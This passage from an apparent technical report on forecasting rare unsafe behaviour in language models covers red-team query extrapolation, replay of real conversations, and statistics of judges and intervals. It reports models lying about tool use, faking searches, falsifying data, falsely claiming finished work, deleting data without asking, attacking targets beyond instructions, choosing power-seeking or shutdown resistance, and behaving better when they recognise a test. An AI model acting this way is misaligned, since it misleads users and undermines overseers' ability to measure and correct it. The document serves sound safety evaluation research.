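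The theory doesn't guarantee that ψ belongs to the Gumbel type, so Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy. A language model's error falls along a similar curve when developers train it with more computing power, and drawing more queries to find the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The case for the method therefore depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the extrapolation is

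The main tests used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to get the answer. Jones and colleagues gave the queries to two of Anthropic's Claude models and to the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling replies.

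They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that −log p has a log-normal distribution and estimates its mean and spread from all the test queries, not only the worst ten. The table converts the average errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into the typical factor by which a forecast was too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate among n queries | 47 | 235 |
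| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure in n runs | 19 | 330 |

The typical error was a factor of 47, but a minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of it. For the highest rate, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method underestimated that rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are usually the more dangerous mistake for a safety team. Larger test sets helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal fit, presumably because the top ten queries out of 1,000 are further into the tail than the top ten out of 100.

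The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of danger, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and measured the share that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest rate among up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for forecasts that used the highest rate in the test set. In some cases, every test query had a rate below 50% but the larger set contained one above 50%. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

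They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before its customers use it. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts are most useful when no system prompt in the test set has pushed the probability above 50%. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the log-normal fit.

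### What the extrapolation assumes

In all these experiments, the researchers randomly split one large pool of queries into a test set and a "deployment" set, so both sets came from the same distribution. Real users may write different queries, and attackers adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such shifts. The experiments are good evidence about extrapolating from a few queries to many, but they provide no evidence about whether estimates made before release match what happens in use.

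They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. In a related experiment on choosing between red-teaming models, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimates grew with the amount of extrapolation.

Even if the distribution stays the same, the line can give wrong predictions if the worst queries differ in kind from those in the test. For example, the ten highest test rates would not reveal a secret phrase that triggers misbehaviour. The method works when the most dangerous queries are more extreme versions of moderately dangerous ones.

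The number of runs required is also a problem for anyone without token probabilities. At 100 replies per query, the team's 6,000 runs would cover 60 queries in a single configuration. Importance sampling can reduce the number of replies needed, and Angell and colleagues used it for a similar extrapolation. The method uses only the ten highest rates, so the team can also save some runs by stopping sampling on a query once its rate is clearly not among them.

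### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues address the difference between test conditions and real ones with a replay method they call deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are types of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it has not done.

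Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of harmful replies for GPT-5.4 by having it reply to conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. A judge based on GPT-5 labelled the replies, and after the release it also labelled about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as well. Because the same judge is used before and after release, any type of harmful reply that it overlooks is missing from both the forecast and the measured rate. A close match therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use without showing that the judge's labels are correct.

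OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, served as the comparison. It is a collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, and it covers nine of the forbidden types of content. When the real rate of one of these nine types changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

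The 92% and 54% are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the 13 concern extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so Challenging Prompts showed a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 8 times out of 14 and Challenging Prompts 9 times. The simulation seems better at detecting large changes, but the evidence comes from few cases.

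The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

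### Is it better than assuming that nothing changes?

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast for GPT-5.4, that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The results did not support this hypothesis. The researchers scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the counts observed after release. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

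| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
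| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which is the kind of warning a developer needs before release. But it underestimated by a factor of 21 the rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was well below the rate for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was three times higher than for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

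These results make the high correlation less impressive. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate well with the actual rates. On the 20 published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The first result favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in categories selected for having changed. Before the release, nobody knows which categories will change that much. A developer could reasonably use the simulation as a warning of large changes and rely on the previous rate for everything else, but it would have to decide which predicted changes to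 believe.

Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the software and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The figures above come from the second set. The first set did not clearly beat either the no-change forecast or Challenging Prompts, but the second set beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. The simulation still did better, in 6 of 9 categories, but by a smaller margin (p = 0.047), and they don't treat the corrected result as confirmation. They also found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates incorrectly, which had made the simulation look better against the no-change forecast. They published all three versions.

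### Changed conversations and unfaithful environments

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. After the release, developers can separate these causes by having the new model also redo its own real conversations. If A is the rate simulated on the old conversations, B is the rate simulated on the new ones, and C is the actual rate, then

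A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A/B measures the effect of changed conversations, since A and B use the same model and simulated environment. B/C measures the effect of the environment, since the conversations in B and C come from the same traffic. The two effects can offset each other, for example if one doubles the forecast and the other halves it.

For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. If the simulation had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because the same web search can return different pages today than it did last month.

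The good result for changed conversations may not hold for every release. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and people used them in similar ways. A model with new tools could attract new kinds of work, for which there are no old conversations to replay. The method also simulates only one reply, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model and what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues say that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

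Real rates also drifted while the same model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting its system prompts during these weeks, which may explain part of the drift. Even a perfect forecast for a model's first week could therefore be wrong for its tenth.

### The rarest behaviour it can detect

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples for the earlier models contained about 200,000 conversations each, so a behaviour at that rate would turn up about once.

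The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. Williams and colleagues used an automated system to search the real GPT-5.4 conversations for new types, and it found none. Assuming that the system would notice any type with at least ten examples and that there were at most ten new types, they could rule out only new types more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate just below that limit would mean about 70,000 cases daily. The same kind of search on simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour.

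A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling could help with such failures. For now, deployment simulation covers common failures, and Jones and colleagues' extrapolation covers rarer ones only if real queries resemble the test queries. Nobody appears to have combined the two and checked the result against real use.

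### Replays by outsiders

Outside testers have no access to a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

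Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the judge used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

The team could replay public conversations in this way, but its budget would limit it to common behaviours. At GPT-5.4's actual rate of calculator hacking, 6,000 replies would contain about two cases.

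### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of the tool calls. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. A judge that cannot tell them apart will pick the simulated one 50% of the time. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

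When GPT-5.4 redid its own past work in this environment, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. This is encouraging, but it tests only the environment. The original record helps the simulator less when a new model takes a different approach from the old one, so the simulator has to invent more.

### Have later forecasts come true?

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The card for GPT-5.5 included early estimates of this kind, for which OpenAI measured forbidden content in a sample meant to resemble everyday traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also predicts changes, based on a replay of GPT-5.5 conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, it forecasts that forbidden sexual content will rise by 40%, bad responses about mental health will fall by roughly 40%, and false claims of finished work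 will fall by about 30%.

These are clear predictions that OpenAI could check later. But it tested many categories for changes without correcting for the number of tests, and each test gives a false alarm up to 10% of the time when nothing has changed. With 20 categories, up to two false alarms would be normal.

OpenAI says it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts in the same card because it had changed its simulation software too much in the meantime. It promises to make this a priority for future cards. The next major card, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, does not appear to contain a check of the July forecasts. The GPT-5.4 results are therefore still the only detailed public comparison between forecasts of this kind made in advance and later use.

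One estimate for agents has been partly checked against real use. The simulation of Codex work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it saw an increase of similar size when its own employees used the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 Codex tasks with two models. The monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 cases for GPT-6 Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Treating the flags as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 69% fewer, so there is clearly a reduction, but its size is uncertain. In these newer simulations, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in about 42% of cases, compared with 49.5% in the original research. The judge was also a newer model, so the simulations may not have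 become less realistic.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. Some settings look more like tests than others, so this can distort the differences between their measured unsafe rates as well as shift all the rates up or down. Suppose two scaffolds both have a true unsafe rate of 2%, and the model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests in the first scaffold and 10% in the second, the measured rates will be 0.2% and 1.8%. The team would conclude that the model is unsafe nine times as often in the second scaffold. A surrogate model would learn the same false difference, and an acquisition rule might then assign most of the remaining runs to settings other than the first scaffold.

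Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of standard tests, often because of an exam-like format or a request for a file with a typical name. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

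A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. For GPT-5.2 in chat, replaying real conversations seems to have eliminated most of the extra remarks seen in the alignment tests.

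The results for newer agents are less reassuring. In the replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI notes that the figures are not strictly comparable because several models produced the original records, and it considers the 42% result from the realism test more informative. It also found that reasoning about grading or monitoring, a broader measure, was almost equally common in real and simulated work. When it excluded all tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check misses any awareness a model doesn't put into words, and according to the same card, Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

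Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, met the same problem. It found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41% of runs at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the maximum. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

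Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that everything was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be weaker evidence about its behaviour on a real network. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their instructions. A model that attacks only when it believes its targets are simulated could therefore still attack real ones by mistake.

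The team can count how often the model mentions being tested in each configuration. If the model looks much safer in one scaffold but also mentions being tested much more often there, the difference in safety may not hold in real use. The team can then replay the same real tasks in both scaffolds and see whether the difference remains. If the model recognises tests without mentioning them, the count will not include those cases, and a replay helps only to the extent that the model cannot tell it from real work.

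## When can the stated uncertainty be trusted?

Every measured rate can be wrong if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. But even if it behaves as it would in real use, the interval around a rate can be too narrow or centred on the wrong value. A 95% interval should come from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The actual percentage is the procedure's *coverage*, and several common mistakes push it far below 95%.

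### Few failures or none

The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. The approximation is inaccurate when there are few failures. If 100 runs produce none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%.

Three other methods avoid this:

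- The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, leaves out a rate only if that rate would give a probability below 2.5% of at least as many failures as the team saw, or of at most as many.
- The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate.
- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution. If all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely beforehand, k failures in n runs lead to a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

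| Method | No failures in 100 runs | 1 failure in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| Exact | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 5.45% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0.18% to 5.45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.24% to 5.39% |

When no failures are observed, the upper limits are above the 3% given by the 3/n rule because these intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule allows 5% at one end.

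In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tests with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The 95% normal intervals from 100 results contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. When the true rate is 1%, they contain it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests have no failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact ones, which tend to be wider than necessary. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, doesn't help, because drawing from 100 results without a failure never produces one. Arawjo compared many methods by simulation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 samples.

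The Bayesian interval can exclude the true rate when failures are rare. After 100 clean runs, its lower end is 0.025%, so it misses a true rate of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). This error overstates the risk, which is the safer direction, but a team that cares only about how high the rate could be should instead report a one-sided upper limit, which is 2.9% here. The interval also depends on the prior. With a prior worth 100 earlier runs, including one failure, the upper end of the two-sided interval falls from 3.6% to 1.8%, but the team can trust the lower figure only if those imaginary runs resemble the new setting.

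### Repeated runs of the same prompt

All these formulas treat runs as independent. Thirty runs of one prompt are good evidence about that prompt but weak evidence about others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per prompt. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a programming benchmark. Dangerous behaviour may have a different correlation, but the figures show how large the effect can be.

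Suppose the team spreads its 6,000 runs over 200 prompts, with 30 runs each. These give as much information as 331 independent runs if ρ = 0.59, and only 210 if ρ = 0.95. If none of the 6,000 runs is unsafe, the 3/n rule with n = 6,000 gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the unsafe rate. For the wider population of prompts from which the 200 came, the limit is closer to 0.9% at ρ = 0.59 or 1.4% at ρ = 0.95. Repeating the same prompts more often hardly helps. At ρ = 0.59, five runs on each of the 200 prompts already give as much information as 298 independent runs, and no number of repeats can raise that above 339. Adding new prompts would help much more. The correction is unnecessary only if the 200 prompts are the whole population of interest.

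A report should also state what it counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a system card in which 4 of 328 prompts counted as failures. The exact interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer sampled five replies per prompt but did not report how many were bad, so the rate per reply, which matters more to users, could be anything from 0.24% (one bad reply for each of the four failed prompts) to 1.2% (all five).

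One remedy is to calculate the result for each prompt first and then compare prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misaligned models, does this in one test, reducing 670 judged replies to 52 distinct prompts. Treating the replies as independent could have made the intervals up to 3.6 times too narrow. Another remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the similarity of results within each group. This standard error is usually too small when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes, and it is zero when there are no failures.

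The team has this problem with its four scaffolds. If a test includes only one source of each kind, its results can't be used to estimate how much sources of that kind differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* therefore takes the missing variance from earlier evaluations, which works if the earlier sources varied about as much as the new ones.

### Stopping when the results look good

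Suppose the true failure rate at a setting is 5%. A fixed batch of 60 runs has a 4.6% chance of containing no failures, so a batch without failures is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But if the team dismisses each failure as a glitch, restarts the count and stops after 60 runs in a row without a failure, it has about a 78% chance of getting that streak within 600 runs. The formula for a fixed batch no longer applies, because the team used the results to decide when to stop.

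A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The team can look after every run and stop whenever it likes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which the interval after n runs is the observed rate plus or minus

b = √(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

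and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, the interval after run n misses the true rate with probability at most δₙ. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ, so the chance of a miss at any point is at most 5%.

For rare failures, this sequence is far too wide. After 6,000 runs with no failures, its upper limit is 4.2%, compared with 0.06% for the exact interval, because its formula allows for the variance of a 50% failure rate.

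Betting gives much tighter limits. For each candidate rate m, a hypothetical player starts with $1 and bets on clean runs at odds that would be fair if the rate were m. If the rate is m, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the team can reject m once the player has $20. If the player always stakes half the money, a failure halves it and a clean run multiplies it by about 1 + m/2. After n clean runs, the team can reject every rate above about 6/n, and each failure raises this limit by about 1.4/n. For 6,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. These limits are valid whenever the team chooses to stop.

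Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined betting with adaptive test selection. On simulated benchmarks of 500 questions, they used earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model would answer correctly, then counted how many questions each selection rule needed to narrow the interval to a given width. The calculation corrects for some questions being more likely to be selected than others, so in theory the interval stays valid even if the predictions are bad.

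Adaptive selection brought no consistent gain. No rule was best in all five simulated situations, and uniform random choice with betting was competitive in every one. In a separate experiment using the betting method, even an adaptive rule with access to the true probability of a correct answer to each question did much worse than uniform choice. This is because a rarely chosen question gets a large correction weight when it comes up, so the player has to bet cautiously to avoid going into debt.

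The evidence is limited because the main comparison used only 16 simulated runs per situation, and the narrowest target width was five percentage points, far too wide for rare failures. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that their code checks only a grid of candidate rates, so it does not guarantee 95% coverage in general. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the large savings reported by Huang and colleagues and by Kher and colleagues, because the uncertainty estimates in those studies depend on a statistical model being right.

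### When the surrogate model is wrong

A surrogate's interval includes only the uncertainty that its assumptions allow. For example, the interval from a regression without interaction terms leaves out uncertainty about whether interactions exist. Even surprising results do not widen the intervals of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel and noise level.

Adaptive testing can make this worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs with short reasoning, 10% with medium and 1% with long, a peak in the middle like the one Jiang and colleagues found. The team fits a surrogate in which the log-odds follow a straight line. Tests at the ends of a line are the most informative for fitting it, so the acquisition rule assigns 1,000 runs to short reasoning and 1,000 to long. The surrogate then predicts a rate of about 1% for medium reasoning, with a 95% interval from 0.65% to 1.5%. More runs at the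 ends would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

If the team had instead spread the 2,000 runs at random over the three lengths, the line would still be wrong, predicting about 4% at every length. But 4% is the correct average, and the team could see that the line doesn't fit because the failures would be concentrated at medium length.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this effect in simulations. Adaptive testing reached good predictions faster than random testing when the fitted family of curves included the true one. When they fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, adaptive testing gave worse predictions than random testing across the whole range and had not caught up after 100 tests. The extra error grew as the true curve departed further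 from a line. They found the same pattern when they simulated people choosing between gambles and fitted the wrong theory of choice.

The extra error almost disappeared when Sloman and colleagues assumed ten times as much noise in the linear model. But assuming more noise weakens the conclusions that the same data can support, which wastes runs if the original model was good. They also recommend statistical tests to check whether the model is wrong, and some exploratory trials. The team's exploratory trials would be the random runs recommended earlier for estimating the average.

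### Checking intervals on settings held back

The team can test its surrogate on settings it did not use for fitting. Suppose it draws 60 settings at random from the reference distribution and runs each 25 times, which uses a quarter of its budget. The surrogate gives intervals for unsafe rates, but the team observes only counts of unsafe runs. For each setting, the team therefore draws a rate from the surrogate's prediction, simulates 25 runs at that rate, repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the simulated counts. About 57 of the 60 real counts should fall within their ranges, or slightly more because counts are whole numbers.

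If only 50 of the 60 counts fall inside their intervals, the intervals are too narrow. A result of 54 or more is less conclusive, because intervals with a true coverage of 85% would still achieve it about one time in five. To check predictions for a new scaffold, the team still has to leave out a whole scaffold, as described earlier.

For low rates, a count of hits is almost useless. If the surrogate predicts 0.01% and the true rate is 0.3%, there is a 93% chance that all 25 runs will be clean and the prediction will pass. A better check is to pool all the held-back runs with predicted rates below, say, 0.1%, and compare the number of failures with the sum of the predicted probabilities. Suppose the predictions for 1,000 such runs add up to 0.5 failures. If four failures occur, on four different prompts, the predictions are almost certainly too low, because the chance of four or more failures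 would be about 0.2% if they were right. If none occur, the team has shown only that the average rate in this group is below about 0.3%, which is six times the predicted average.

The team can compare two surrogates by the log likelihood of their forecasts. A forecast of q scores log q if the run is unsafe and log(1 − q) if it is safe. The average score is highest when q equals the true rate, so overconfidence lowers it. A forecast of zero scores minus infinity if the run is unsafe.

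The team should add up these scores separately for low and high predicted rates. If the true rate is 30%, a forecast of 20% scores worse than a perfect forecast by an average of 0.028 per run. If the true rate is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.01% scores worse by only 0.0014, although it is too low by a factor of ten. In a combined total, a modest improvement at risky settings would outweigh a serious mistake at apparently safe ones.

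Intervals have a similar score, which Arawjo uses to compare methods in simulations where the true values are known. The penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus, if it misses the true value, 40 times its distance from that value. Very wide intervals therefore score badly even if they never miss. Arawjo also reports the worst coverage across different kinds of data, because average coverage can be good even when the intervals fail on one kind.

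### Judge errors when failures are rare

So far, every interval has taken the judge's labels as correct. Let p be the true unsafe rate, r the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of unsafe runs it flags), and f its *false-positive rate* (the share of safe runs it flags). The apparent rate is then

a = rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The apparent rate is 0.00009 + 0.0009999, or about 1 in 900, which is 11 times too high. Only 8% of the flagged runs are unsafe. More runs would narrow the interval around this inflated rate without correcting it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. If 0.1% of views go to content that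 breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

High agreement with human labels does not solve this, because a judge that labeled every run safe would still agree with people on 99.99% of runs in the example.

If the team knows r and f, it can recover the true rate. Subtracting f from both sides of the equation gives a − f = p(r − f), and therefore

p = (a − f)/(r − f)

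Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the team believes f is 0.09% when it is actually 0.1%, the corrected rate rises to 2.1 in 10,000. If it believes f is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative.

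The team estimates the judge's false-positive rate from runs that people have labelled safe. To keep the error from this estimate below 50% of the true rate, the team would need about 490,000 human labels. If the team ignored the judge and had people label randomly chosen runs, 40,000 labels would give the same precision.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in r and f. With m₀ labelled safe runs and m₁ labelled unsafe ones, the variance is approximately

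[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

For small p, the last term in the brackets is tiny, so nearly all the labelling effort should go to safe runs. Ten labelled failures would limit the error from an uncertain sensitivity to about 10% of the rate.

*Prediction-powered inference* instead takes the average difference between the judge's and people's labels on a random sample and subtracts it from the apparent rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on human choices between chatbot replies, using human labels for 10% of the data. In some cases, nominal 90% intervals from the raw judge labels never contained the true value. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. Intervals from a tuned version of prediction-powered inference contained it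 about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide.

The true rates in that comparison were all close to 50%, and the tuned method's advantage does not make rare failures easy to measure. Arawjo suggests not using a judge if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is below 0.2. In the example it is 0.07, even though the judge labels 99.9% of safe runs correctly. Using the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 7%, provided that people label a random sample.

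Having people read every flagged run takes much less work. In a million runs, the judge would flag about 1,090, of which about 90 would be unsafe. Once people have removed the false alarms, the team can divide the number of confirmed failures by the judge's sensitivity, r, and by the number of runs. The relative error is then about 10%, plus the uncertainty in r. In the team's 6,000 runs, the judge would flag only six or seven.

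Human checks matter even more with importance sampling. In the earlier example, half of the 500 replies were unsafe and had weights of 1/5,000, while the safe replies had weights of about 2. A single false alarm among the 250 safe replies would raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.41%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%. At Pinterest, where sampling weights also vary, Dobi and colleagues look for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted detections, and have experts review those detections before accepting a sudden rise as real.

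### When the judge reports nothing

Reading the flagged runs does not reveal the failures the judge missed. If people read 3,000 unflagged runs and find no failure, they have shown only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are unsafe, a limit ten times the rate in the example. The estimate therefore relies on the judge's sensitivity.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check for failed conversations flagged none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the apparent rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives −f/(r − f), where r is the check's true-positive rate and f is its false-positive rate. This estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

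If a judge flags none of n runs and the team knows its sensitivity r from other evidence, the team can set an upper limit of about 3/(nr) on the rate of dangerous behavior. For 100 runs, the limit is 3.3% if the sensitivity is 90% and 15% if it is 20%. If the sensitivity is zero, there is no limit. The team can't infer the sensitivity from the lack of flags alone.

The fault in the ordering agent was partly in the software around the judge. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the notes had no effect because the final check covered only crashes and a few fixed rules. The team should therefore test the whole procedure by inserting runs that people have confirmed as unsafe. If the procedure flags 30 out of 30 such runs, its sensitivity to that kind of failure is probably above 90%. A less safe copy of the model can supply the examples,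 but if its failures are more obvious than the real ones, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

### Judge errors that vary between settings

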